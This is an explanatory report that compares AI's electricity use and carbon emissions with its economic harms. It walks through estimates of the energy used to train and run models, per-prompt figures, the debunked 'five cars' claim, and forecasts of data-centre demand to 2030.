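# AI's energy use as a climate concern, compared with job loss and market concentration

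## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) affects the climate because the computers that train and run it use electricity, much of which still comes from burning coal and gas. It affects the economy because employers can use it for work they used to pay people to do, and because so few companies can afford to build the largest systems that markets and income may become more concentrated. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics and advises governments, noted in its 2026 review of AI and energy that surveys increasingly find citizens concerned about AI's effect on jobs, the economy, the environment and society. The question is whether AI's electricity use is a serious climate problem, and whether it deserves more or less public concern than the economic harms.

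### Three claims that people run together

An argument about AI and the climate usually contains three claims. The significance claim is that AI's emissions are large enough to matter. The comparison claim is that those emissions do more harm, or less, than AI's economic effects. The priority claim is that one of these harms should dominate public concern. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a person can accept any one of them without the others.

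Whether AI's energy use is a significant climate concern depends on how significance is measured. Campaigners, journalists and researchers have warned that new data centres could slow or even reverse the shift to net-zero emissions, as Gabbatiss (2025) reported in *AI* for the climate news site Carbon Brief. Gabbatiss added that the "doubling" and "tripling" in many headlines starts from a low baseline. The IEA's *AI and climate change* supports both points: data centres produce a small share of the world's emissions, but they are also among the few sectors, with road transport and aviation, whose emissions the agency expects to rise up to 2030. People who agree on these figures can therefore call the problem minor because the share is small, or serious because data centre emissions are expected to rise when total emissions have to fall.

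Comparing the harms is harder than judging whether AI's emissions are significant, because a tonne of carbon dioxide and a lost job have no natural common unit. An analyst has to convert both into money or some measure of welfare, which requires value judgments, such as how much weight to give a loss in 2100 relative to a loss today, or a farmer's failed harvest in a poor country relative to a designer's lost salary in a rich one. AI's emissions could be significant and still be the smaller of the two harms, and both harms could turn out to be modest.

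Priority is a judgement about which concern deserves attention first, and the size of the harm is only one factor in it. A voter who thinks job losses from AI will do more harm than its emissions might still put the climate first, because governments can compensate people who lose wages, whereas much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. A second voter might think the emissions will do more harm but still put jobs first, because climate policy already applies to power stations whoever buys their electricity, while few policies address work that AI takes over. A third could reject the claim that either concern needs priority, since an energy regulator and a labour ministry can act in the same year.

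Ranking AI's harms can show which is larger, but not whether AI is worth having, because it leaves out most of the social and economic benefits. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) argues for weighing the costs and benefits of each application across environment, society and economy together. It gives digital entertainment as a use whose social or economic benefits could outweigh its environmental harm.

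### How electricity becomes AI output

A data centre is a building full of computer servers, normally powered through a grid connection. Transformers lower the voltage for the equipment, cables carry the current to racks of servers, and batteries and backup generators supply power during outages. Ordinary servers use central processing units, general-purpose chips that carry out a program's instructions. AI servers add accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations in parallel. This suits AI because a model is stored as a very large set of numbers, and producing an answer means repeatedly multiplying and adding them.

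In 2025, a top-end GPU could draw up to 1,000 watts, about as much as a toaster (IEA, *Energy and AI*). The processors, memory and network switches around the GPUs roughly double that draw. Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of. In modern sites, according to the research group Epoch AI, a liquid coolant absorbs the heat as it flows through metal plates, carries it out of the rack and passes it to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. Cooling accounts for about 7 per cent of electricity consumption at efficient "hyperscale" sites, the very large ones that the major technology companies run, and for over 30 per cent at less efficient sites that businesses run for their own use, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*.

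The servers do two kinds of AI computation, training and inference. Training produces the model before its release. Over weeks or months, thousands of GPUs process data and adjust the model's numbers until its output fits the patterns in that data. Inference is the computation done each time someone uses the finished model, so it continues for as long as the model has users. The energy of an AI query has no single value, because the amount of computation varies with the length of the question and answer, the size of the model, whether the output is text or video, and how much intermediate reasoning the model does before it replies. An AI agent, which works through a task in many steps, may run inference dozens of times for a single request.

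Grid connections deserve more attention than they usually get, because delays can change which fuel a data centre runs on. According to the IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*, a conventional data centre may need 10 to 25 megawatts, while a large AI-focused one (built mainly for the specialised chips that train and run models) may need 100 megawatts or more. AI-focused sites also have a different pattern of power use from hour to hour, and their server load can repeatedly swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second, as the IEA found in its 2026 review. Grid companies take years to connect loads of this kind, so some developers in the United States are planning their own gas-fired plants on site.

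### Power, energy and carbon

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the amount it uses over a period, or power multiplied by time. A site that draws 1 gigawatt (a billion watts) through all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). The TWh, equal to a billion kilowatt-hours, is the usual unit for the yearly consumption of countries and industries. Much confusion comes from comparing the power figures in announcements of new data centres with the energy figures in national statistics.

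A 1-gigawatt site can use at most 8.76 TWh a year. Operators fill their buildings with servers gradually and often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first. If the average load is half the maximum, the site uses 4.38 TWh. Consumption does not fall to zero when the workload does, because an idle modern server still draws around 35 per cent of its rated power, according to the IEA. Anyone converting announced gigawatts into yearly consumption has to assume an average load and check whether the gigawatts cover the whole site or only the computers inside it.

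Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. A PUE of 2 means that cooling and other overhead use as much electricity as computing. The IEA gives this as typical of sites that businesses run for themselves; the best hyperscale sites have a PUE just under 1.15. Because PUE measures only overhead relative to computing, it can get worse even as total consumption falls. A site that uses 100 units of electricity for computing and 20 for overhead has a PUE of 1.20. If better servers cut computing to 80 units and overhead falls to 18, total consumption drops from 120 to 98, but the PUE rises to about 1.23.

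Carbon intensity is the number of grams of carbon dioxide that power plants emit per kilowatt-hour of electricity. With it, the basic calculation is short:

emissions = electricity at the computers × PUE × carbon intensity

The last two terms can change the answer greatly. Rottenberg and colleagues list a carbon intensity of 429 grams per kilowatt-hour for the grid used to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. They list 57 grams for BLOOM, an open model trained in France, where nuclear plants supply most of the power. One kilowatt-hour of computing at a PUE of 1.15 on the French grid causes about 66 grams of emissions. The same computing at a PUE of 2 on the GPT-3 grid causes 858 grams, about thirteen times as much. Companies that subtract the clean power they buy under contract report still lower figures.

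### The economic terms

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Displacement is the loss of jobs, hiring or pay because AI does work that people used to do. Exposure indicates how much displacement is possible, somewhat as a site's rated power indicates how much energy it could use in a year. How much displacement occurs depends on what employers and customers do. A translator whose work is highly exposed might lose clients, or might translate three times as many pages for the same clients.

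Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales. Labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay rather than to the owners of capital. These measures can move separately. The labour share falls when profits grow faster than wages, even if nobody loses a job, and a dominant supplier can raise prices without replacing any workers. "AI's economic harm" therefore covers several quantities, and a comparison with climate harm has to state which it includes.

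### Why AI and data centres are different quantities

The world's data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025, roughly 1.5 per cent of all electricity, and AI-focused sites used about a third of that, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*, which relies on IEA data. The other data centres' uses include video streaming, online maps, banking and messaging, as the data scientist Ritchie notes in *How much electricity does AI consume?*

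Even the one-third figure is a proxy for AI's consumption, which nobody has measured directly. The IEA explained why in 2025. Companies that rent out space in data centres often cannot see what their tenants' servers are doing. Analysts define AI differently, and some leave out its older forms. And as AI spreads through ordinary software, AI tasks become harder to separate from other tasks.

One common proxy for AI's electricity use is the electricity used by accelerated servers, which have GPUs or similar chips. In 2024 these servers used 15 per cent of all data-centre electricity, excluding the cooling and other overhead they require. Including a proportional share of that overhead raises the figure to 24 per cent, which was their share of all server electricity. This method misses some inference that runs on ordinary servers and includes some scientific simulations unrelated to AI. Counting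 all the electricity used at AI-focused sites captures the overhead, but it misses AI work in general-purpose data centres and includes any other work done at the AI-focused sites. An article that puts AI's share at 15 per cent and another that puts it at a third can both be right, because they cover different years and use different definitions.

Using figures for all data centres as if they were AI's overstates AI's electricity consumption about threefold and understates its growth. The headline *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030*, from the solar-industry news site PV Tech, understates AI's growth in this way. In the article itself, the doubling is the forecast for all data centres, while demand from AI-optimised ones more than quadruples. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a set of IEA slides, splits a newer forecast that starts from 2025. Consumption triples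 by 2030 at AI-focused sites and grows by 40 per cent at conventional ones, so the total, which roughly doubles, describes neither group well.

National figures have the same weakness. Our World in Data's *Share of total electricity demand coming from data centers* (2026) warns that its country data cannot be used to estimate AI's share separately. A country's share may be high because it attracted cloud-storage and social-media companies long before the current AI models existed.

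Treating data-centre emissions as AI's emissions overstates the climate harm in a ranking of AI's harms. The IEA's emissions figures cover all data-centre workloads, "of which AI is a subset". Comparing those emissions with the jobs lost to AI would count streamed films and bank transfers on the climate side but only AI on the economic side. The data-centre total is useful here only as an upper limit on the emissions from running AI in data centres. That limit does not cover AI that runs on phones and laptops, or the manufacture of chips and servers.

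### The steps of the assessment

The assessment starts with the electricity used to train one model and to run it each time, then builds up to world demand. It uses carbon intensity to convert that demand into emissions, and climate science to estimate the resulting warming and damage. It then adjusts the total for emissions that AI avoids or adds elsewhere, and considers how data centres affect bills, water and air nearby. Next it covers the economic effects, first on jobs and then on the concentration of markets and income. Finally, it examines public fears and government action before ranking the climate and economic harms.

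## Estimating the electricity used to train and run a model

Companies can measure the electricity their own equipment uses for training and inference, but few publish the results. Outsiders therefore calculate most public estimates from chip counts, running times and assumptions about how heavily the chips were used.

### The training calculation

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, give a short formula for the electricity that a training run uses:

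electricity = number of chips × average power per chip × hours × PUE

Developers often report the number of chips and the hours as a single figure, chip-hours. A thousand chips running for ten hours make 10,000 chip-hours. Meta disclosed this figure for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in 2024. The run took about 31 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs, each of which can draw up to 700 watts:

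31 million chip-hours × 700 watts ≈ 22 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

This figure counts only the GPUs and assumes that they ran at full power throughout. According to Epoch AI, average draw during training is around three-quarters of the peak. To include the rest of the site, Epoch AI multiplies GPU power for H100 systems by 2.03 for other hardware, such as network switches, and then by a PUE of 1.2. With all three adjustments, the Llama run comes to about 40 GWh, nearly twice the figure for the GPUs alone.

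Epoch AI used the same method for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It estimated 246 million chip-hours on the same kind of GPU, about eight times as many as for Llama:

246 million chip-hours × 700 watts × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 GWh

The chip-hours are the least certain number in this calculation. Epoch AI inferred them from xAI's disclosures about its previous model and from often vague public statements about how far xAI had scaled up. If the true number was half as large, the electricity used was also half the estimate. The overhead is better supported. In a separate analysis of newer Nvidia systems, Epoch AI found that a whole site draws about 2.44 watts at peak for every watt its GPUs draw, which matches 2.03 times 1.2.

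A site drawing a steady gigawatt would use 310 GWh in 13 days. Ostrovsky (2026), in Epoch AI's overview *What you need to know about AI energy use*, compares the run's electricity to the energy a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. That comparison counts all the energy Americans use, including petrol and gas. If it counted only electricity, the town would have about 25,000 people.

A model's size, usually measured by its number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), is a poor guide to its training energy. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training Google's T5, with 11 billion parameters, used 86 megawatt-hours (MWh), while training GShard, with 600 billion, used only 24. GShard needs much less computation than its size suggests because it is a "sparse" model, in which each piece of text passes through only a small part of the network.

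### How fast training runs are growing

Epoch AI estimates that the power needed to train a frontier model has grown about 2.1-fold a year since 2010 (90 per cent confidence range 1.9 to 2.2). It fitted this trend to 45 models, each among the ten largest by training computation when it was released. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 drew about 4.8 megawatts in 2020, GPT-4 about 19 in 2023, and xAI's Grok 3 about 110 in 2025. The trend describes only the largest training runs, and some good models need much less power. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2.7 megawatts, an eighth of what Epoch AI lists for Llama 3.1 405B.

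Training computation has grown about fourfold a year, faster than the power it requires. Epoch AI attributes the gap to chips that became 12 times more efficient in a decade, an eightfold gain from storing numbers less precisely, and runs that became four times longer. Longer runs do not save energy, because spreading the same computation over twice as many days halves the power but leaves the total electricity unchanged. Energy per run has therefore grown faster than power, at about 2.4-fold a year if runs lengthened evenly over ten years.

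Epoch AI and EPRI, a US electricity research institute, forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 will probably draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. A 100-day run at 4 gigawatts would use 9.6 TWh, about 30 times the estimate for Grok 4. The forecast assumes that developers keep finding the money, chips and grid connections to continue the trend.

Figures for a final training run also leave out most of the work of developing a model, including experiments, abandoned designs and models that are never released. Ostrovsky reports that final runs made up less than a quarter of spending on research and development computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. If xAI's ratio was similar, the research behind Grok 4 used more than 1.2 TWh.

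### The "five cars" estimate

For years the best-known figure on AI and the climate was that training one model emits as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes. The figure comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), but it is an estimate for neural architecture search, which trains many candidate models to find a good design and is much rarer than training one model.

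Strubell and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran several language models on their own GPUs for up to a day each and sampled the chips' power draw. They combined these readings with the training times and hardware that the models' developers had published, applied a PUE of 1.58 (the data-centre average in 2018) and converted the electricity into emissions using average US emissions per kilowatt-hour. One was the larger version of the Transformer, a translation model whose design underlies today's chatbots. Training it on eight GPUs took 84 hours, used 201 kilowatt-hours and caused 192 pounds (87 kilograms) of emissions.

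The five-car comparison comes from another row of the same table. Google researchers had run an architecture search, which automatically tries thousands of model designs and keeps the best. Strubell and colleagues knew that the search had taken 979 million training steps and that training the full-size Transformer took 84 hours for 300,000 steps. They calculated that the search would take 274,120 hours on eight GPUs, as if Google had trained the full-size Transformer about 3,260 times. They estimated the resulting emissions at 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes. A car emits about 126,000 pounds over its lifetime, including fuel.

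Patterson and colleagues then reconstructed what Google had run. The search had tested its candidates on a small version of the task, and Google had scaled up only the winner to full size. The published figure was therefore 18.7 times too high for an organisation with average equipment. Google had also used its own specialised chips in an unusually efficient data centre, so the figure was 88 times too high for its actual search. The corrected total was 3.2 tonnes, less than the emissions from three passengers' return flights between San Francisco and New York. Most of Patterson's co-authors worked for Google and had an interest in a low number, but the largest part of the correction came from how the search worked rather than from the efficiency of Google's data centre.

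The search may even have saved energy overall. Google used the resulting design, the Evolved Transformer, to build a chatbot called Meena, and Patterson and colleagues calculated that this choice alone avoided 48 tonnes of emissions. A follow-up, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), described a later search that found a design 4.2 times faster to train than the original Transformer. The forecast in its title has not held up so far, at least for the electricity used by the largest models, whose training power has kept doubling every year.

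Masley, a blogger who considers most fears about data centres unfounded, has traced how the figure spread. A 2019 headline in *MIT Technology Review* attributed the five cars to training "a single AI model", although ordinary training in the same study caused about 1/3,300 of those emissions. A widely cited 2021 paper on the dangers of language models treated the figure as typical of training. Another article converted it into 125 return flights between New York and Beijing, without explaining that this meant the emissions of 125 passengers, not 125 full aircraft. The press barely covered the correction.

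The five-cars claim from 2019 greatly overstated the emissions of the search it described, but training a frontier model now emits far more than that figure. Epoch AI estimates about 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide for Grok 4, more than 500 times the 2019 figure. Strubell's team was also right that developing a model can use far more electricity than its final training run. They logged 4,789 training jobs over 172 days for one of their own models.

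### What the energy of a prompt includes

Estimates of the electricity used by a single chatbot prompt differ partly because they include different equipment. The narrowest count only the AI chips while they work on an answer. Wider estimates add the ordinary processors and memory that serve those chips, then the idle machines kept ready for surges in traffic, and finally cooling and power losses.

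Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured all of these for Google's Gemini assistant. They took readings from the power supplies of the machines that served the app, including those running the smaller models that sort and route prompts. They added up each model's electricity use over a day or longer and divided it by the number of prompts. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. The chips accounted for 0.14 Wh, the host machines for 0.06, and idle capacity and overhead for about 0.02 each. The figure dropped to 0.10 Wh when the team counted only the chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres. Laboratory tests on a fully occupied chip produce this narrower kind of figure.

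The median of 0.24 Wh per Gemini prompt reported by Elsworth and colleagues is one model's average, not the energy used by a single prompt. They calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind the app, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. They chose this method because a minority of prompts, such as very long ones, use a disproportionate amount of energy and would raise an ordinary average. The figure is a reasonable guide to a typical question, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would understate Gemini's total consumption if heavy prompts use as much energy as Elsworth and colleagues suggest. The figure also excludes training, the user's device, the external network, and requests for images or video.

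Estimates of energy per prompt depend as much on how many requests a chip handles at once as on which equipment is counted. A GPU that processes many requests together, a practice called batching, uses less energy on each. Elsworth and colleagues point to two tests of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that differ sixfold, with one implying about 1.7 Wh per prompt and the other less than 0.3 Wh. Some tests process one request at a time to make models easier to compare, but large services have good reason to avoid doing so. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a study published by Microsoft, likewise argue that public estimates often overlook how efficiently large services run.

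Company disclosures are difficult to compare because, as Mytton notes in *Energy use of AI inference*, the companies used different boundaries, workloads and units. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave an energy figure for the average ChatGPT query in a blog post but did not explain how it was calculated. The French developer Mistral published emissions and water use for a 400-token answer (a token is a word or part of a word), calculated on a life-cycle basis.

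### Where "ten times a search" comes from

Many articles state that a chatbot query uses ten times as much electricity as a web search. Brookings, a US think tank, puts the figures at 2.9 Wh for a ChatGPT query in 2024 and 0.3 Wh for a conventional Google search. The chatbot figure originated in a 2023 article by Alex de Vries in the journal *Joule*. According to Elsworth and colleagues, de Vries calculated about 3 Wh from the published specifications of an older Nvidia chip, a model size of 175 billion parameters, and assumptions about the length of questions and answers, without measuring any queries.

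In 2025 Epoch AI repeated this kind of calculation with newer chips and a model that activates fewer parameters per token. It estimated that a typical ChatGPT query uses about 0.3 Wh, roughly the same as the old figure for a search. Epoch AI warned that long inputs and answers could use substantially more.

| Estimate | What it covers | Wh per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| De Vries, 2023 | ChatGPT, calculated from chip specifications and assumed usage | about 3 |
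| Epoch AI, 2025 | Typical ChatGPT query, calculated with newer chips and model | about 0.3 |
| Altman, 2025 | Average ChatGPT query, boundary not stated | 0.34 |
| Elsworth and colleagues, narrow boundary | Gemini text prompt, active AI chips at the most efficient sites | 0.10 |
| Elsworth and colleagues, full boundary | Median Gemini text prompt, with host machines, idle capacity and overhead | 0.24 |
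| Ostrovsky, 2026 | 100-word message to a free chatbot, with a share of development | about 0.6 |

De Vries's estimate of 3 Wh may have been right for 2023, even though newer figures are lower. Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies that the figure was about 8 Wh in May 2024. Compared with that, 3 Wh looks reasonable for a different company's chatbot a year earlier. But the technology has since changed, so it is a mistake to keep quoting the estimate.

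The IEA calculated in April 2026 that if simple AI text queries replaced all conventional internet searches, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres consume. Ritchie sets out the arithmetic: 10 billion queries a day at 1 Wh each come to 3.65 TWh a year. Because 1 Wh is well above most of the recent estimates, the figure for short text questions could be nearer 1 TWh.

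### A light user and a heavy user

Simple text queries are a shrinking share of AI use. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* describes a move from chat to reasoning models, which generate many more tokens before they answer, and then to agents. The IEA found that video generation, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query.

Ritchie reports an IEA comparison of the electricity that text and agent tasks use, counting the GPUs alone. A text query takes about 0.05 Wh on a medium-sized model and about 0.3 Wh on a large one. A task for an agent that also uses reasoning takes about 50 Wh, which is 1,000 times the smaller text figure and more than 150 times the larger one. The agent makes only four to six calls to the model, or roughly 10 Wh per call, so long chains of reasoning explain most of the increase. Ritchie found no good data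 on the energy used per video or on how many videos people generate.

Ritchie used these figures to compare two kinds of user. The light user asks a chatbot 100 questions in a day at 0.3 Wh each:

100 × 0.3 Wh = 30 Wh

An average American accounts for that much electricity in just over a minute. The heavy user gives an agent four tasks an hour for six hours. Ritchie doubles the 50 Wh to cover the rest of the data centre:

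24 × 100 Wh = 2,400 Wh, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours

In a day, the heavy user consumes 80 times as much electricity as the light user. This is about 7 per cent of an average American's daily electricity use, and roughly what it takes to run a tumble dryer once or drive an electric car eight miles. Over 230 working days, the heavy user consumes about 550 kilowatt-hours, compared with 11 kilowatt-hours a year for the light user, who asks 100 questions every day.

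The heavy user's figure is less certain than the light user's because it is based on tests of openly available models, and a commercial service with better batching might need much less electricity. If the tests overstated consumption sixfold, which is the gap between the two Llama results, the heavy user would consume 0.4 kilowatt-hours a day, still 13 times as much as the light user. The figure could also be too low, because Ritchie's user runs one agent at a time, and someone who runs five in parallel could use five times as much.

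For most people, guilt about asking a chatbot questions is misplaced. Ostrovsky calculates that an average American household would have to send more than 400 messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1 per cent, even counting a share of the electricity used to develop the model. This doesn't apply to people who have agents working all day, and their number affects AI's total electricity use far more than the number of people who ask simple questions.

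### Why the total rises as each task gets cheaper

The energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years, according to the IEA. Better chips explain only a small part of this, since Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in hardware efficiency at roughly 40 per cent a year. The rest comes mainly from software and from models that need less computation for the same answer. Google attributed a factor of 23 in its 33-fold reduction in energy per median prompt to improvements in its models, and a factor of 1.4 to keeping its machines busier. One of its methods is to use a large model to train a smaller one, which then serves most users. Moving ordinary questions to a smaller model can reduce the median sharply even if the largest models improve much less.

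Total consumption is the number of tasks of each kind multiplied by the energy per task, summed over all kinds. It can rise even when the energy per task falls for every kind. Suppose a service answers 1,000 text questions a day at 3 Wh each, using 3,000 Wh. A year later, each question takes 0.3 Wh, 90 per cent less, and people ask twice as many, so text uses 600 Wh. If the same customers also start 50 agent tasks a day at 100 Wh each, the total rises to 5,600 Wh, 87 per cent more than the year before.

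The IEA reports that active users of the major AI providers tripled in a year. If those users had kept to the same tasks while the energy used per task fell tenfold, electricity use would have dropped by 70 per cent. Instead, consumption at AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025. Heavier tasks, more tasks per person, more training, or AI features missing from the user counts must account for the difference, which is about fivefold. This calculation is rough because the tenfold figure does not apply equally to every task.

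Some of this growth is rebound, the extra use that follows when something becomes cheaper or more efficient. A company that can answer a question with a tenth of the electricity can afford to offer the answer free, place it above every page of search results, or let the model reason ten times as long. Other growth would probably have happened anyway, because newer models can do work that older ones could not do at all. Usage statistics cannot separate the two, so it would be wrong to blame efficiency for the whole increase, or to expect efficiency alone to stop it.

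Efficiency gains sometimes keep pace with demand. Patterson and colleagues cite a 2020 paper in *Science* that found the world's data centres used only 6 per cent more energy than in 2010, although their computing capacity had grown by 550 per cent. Efficiency has not kept pace with demand for AI so far. Ostrovsky concludes that larger models have outweighed the savings because they are more capable and attract more customers. ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026.

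### How much goes to training and how much to use

A common claim, which Brookings repeats as the upper end of some estimates, is that inference accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of AI's computing. Patterson and colleagues traced figures in this range to 2019 statements by two companies. Nvidia, which sells the chips, estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of machine-learning work was inference, and Amazon's cloud business put inference at 90 per cent of demand among its customers. Both statements predate ChatGPT and describe computing work, not metered electricity. The figures may still be about right, but they are weak evidence for 2026.

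The split between training and inference energy determines which savings are worth pursuing. Patterson and colleagues give an example in which training takes 10 per cent of the energy and inference 90. In that case, a design that doubles training energy but cuts inference energy by a fifth lowers the total by 8 per cent. If the shares were equal, the same design would raise the total by 40 per cent.

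The number of prompts also affects how much training adds to each one. If people send a model a billion prompts a day for a year, a 310-GWh training run adds about 0.85 Wh to each prompt, which is more than inference uses in most estimates. At 100 million prompts a day, it adds 8.5 Wh. Masley argues that training should always be judged against the number of people who use the result, as with any mass-produced good. That test is fair for a popular model, but models that few people use or that companies never release do badly on it.

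Ritchie points out that even 10 billion simple text queries to chatbots a day, at 1 Wh each, would account for only about 2 per cent of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Final training runs also account for little, since Grok 4's used only 0.2 per cent of that amount. If research and development in total took four times the energy of the final run, then twenty models with final runs of that size in a year would use 25 TWh, or 16 per cent. If it took ten times as much as the final run, the share would be 40 per cent. There is too little public information to choose between these cases.

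Ritchie thinks the rest most plausibly comes from AI that people use without asking for it, such as summaries in search results, social media feeds, advertising, translation and content moderation. Business software, scientific work, images and video add more. Companies do not publish a breakdown, so the purpose of the electricity is uncertain. The approximate total is not, because the IEA estimates it from the number of servers that manufacturers ship and the power they draw, rather than by adding up queries.

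## Adding up data-centre electricity demand to 2030 and beyond

Nobody meters all the world's data centres, so every total for their electricity use is an estimate. Analysts count either the chips and servers that manufacturers ship or the sites where companies install them. Forecasts for the same country and year can differ by a factor of two, mostly because analysts have to assume things that neither method measures, such as how heavily companies use the servers and how many planned sites they will finish.

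### Counting chips

Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, describe the shipment method in detail. They work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a research centre that the US government funds. They start from market researchers' figures for the servers and AI chips sold each year and assume a working life for each type, which tells them how many are running. They then estimate each server's average draw over a year:

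average power = operating power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the computing a server does in a year as a share of the most it could do. Multiplying the average power draw per server by the number of servers and the hours in a year gives the servers' annual electricity use. Adding the electricity used by storage and network equipment, then multiplying the sum by power usage effectiveness (PUE) to account for cooling and other overhead, gives the total for the data centres.

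Small changes in utilisation and idle power can greatly change a server's electricity use. An AI server that draws 8 kilowatts when working and 2 when idle averages 3.2 kilowatts at 20 per cent utilisation. If utilisation were 30 per cent and idle draw 3 kilowatts, it would average 4.5 kilowatts, which is 41 per cent more.

Smith and colleagues had few measurements to guide these choices. For servers that answer users' requests, they assumed that utilisation would reach 20 per cent by 2030, half the level in their laboratory's previous report. Industry experts had told them that operators install enough servers for the busiest hours, which leaves many underused at other times. In tests at another US laboratory, idle servers drew 20 per cent of their rated maximum power, but some experts thought the figure could reach 50 per cent at commercial sites that keep servers ready to respond quickly.

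The shipment figures are also uncertain. Manufacturers' orders extend only six months to two years ahead, and figures for later years are market forecasts. Recent forecasts of the number of AI chips shipped in 2030 are up to 50 per cent lower than earlier ones, while expected revenue has risen, because buyers are moving to fewer and more powerful chips. One dataset assigns all custom chips, which companies such as Google design for themselves, to the United States, although Google runs some of its own in Taiwan and the Netherlands. The method can also count chips as running when they have been delivered but not yet installed in a building with power.

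### Counting sites

The other method is to list data centres from permits, utility records, grid applications and satellite images, then estimate the load at each. It shows where demand is growing, which shipment data cannot do well, and can detect new construction quickly. According to satellite tracking described in the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the capacity of the most advanced AI sites more than tripled in 18 months.

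A list of data-centre sites tends to miss the smaller ones. A Harvard-led study counted only US hyperscale sites and found that they used almost 2 per cent of the country's electricity between 2024 and 2025, according to CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25* (2026) reports that 403 sites used 82 TWh over 12 months. Smith and colleagues estimate that all US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024. The periods differ slightly, but most of the gap must come from the rented buildings and company server rooms that a hyperscale count leaves out.

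A building's size or grid connection also indicates only how much electricity it could use. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use around 50 per cent of their connection capacity on average, but describe the figure as poorly documented. Assuming 80 per cent instead raises the estimated total for the same sites by 60 per cent.

Company reports offer a partial check on both methods. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta together used 110 TWh worldwide in 2024, 20 per cent more than the year before, according to the IEA's April 2026 report. This total is partly an estimate, because the agency had to work out Amazon's electricity use from the company's water figures.

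### The world forecast

The IEA builds its world forecast from server shipments. In April 2025 it expected data centres to use about 945 TWh in 2030, slightly more than Japan's total electricity consumption, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). A year later the IEA reported that demand had grown 17 per cent in 2025, to 485 TWh, and raised its 2030 forecast only slightly, to 950 TWh. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 then gave about 1,000 TWh, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) notes that this figure belongs to the agency's Stated Policies Scenario. The 950 TWh came from a "Base Case", so the two may not be strictly comparable.

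These forecasts have been steady, and growth in 2025 matched the agency's projection, but one accurate year is weak evidence about the next five. Demand would have to grow by about 14 per cent a year to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. If the 17 per cent rate of 2025 continued, demand would reach about 1,060 TWh in 2030, not far above the latest forecast.

The bigger assumption is that the growth rate of electricity use at AI-focused sites will halve. In its central forecast, the IEA expects their use to rise from about 155 TWh in 2025 to around 465 TWh in 2030, or about 25 per cent a year. If it kept growing by 50 per cent a year, as it did in 2025, it would reach nearly 1,200 TWh, more than the agency forecasts for all data centres. The main reason to expect slower growth is a shortage of equipment, grid connections and money.

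### The forecast for the United States

Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres used 4.7 per cent of the country's electricity in 2024. In their main case, data-centre consumption rises from 192 TWh that year to 464 TWh in 2028 and 649 TWh in 2030. They changed one group of assumptions at a time to see which affected the projections most.

| Assumption changed | US data centres in 2030 (TWh) | Share of US electricity (%) |
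|---|---|---|
| None (main case) | 649 | 11.8 |
| 15 per cent fewer AI chips installed | 578 | 10.5 |
| 15 per cent more custom AI chips | 664 | 12.1 |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 | 10.7 |
| AI servers work harder and draw more when idle | 782 | 14.2 |
| All low assumptions together | 521 | 9.5 |
| All high assumptions together | 843 | 15.3 |

A shorter chip life lowers the total because Smith and colleagues hold yearly sales constant, so fewer chips are running at any time. The largest change, 133 TWh, comes from utilisation and idle power, which data centre companies could measure and publish.

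The site method gives a similar range. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) uses the capacity operating, under construction and announced in each state to project that data centres will use 9 to 17 per cent of US electricity by 2030. That range is 60 per cent higher than the one in EPRI's earlier scenarios.

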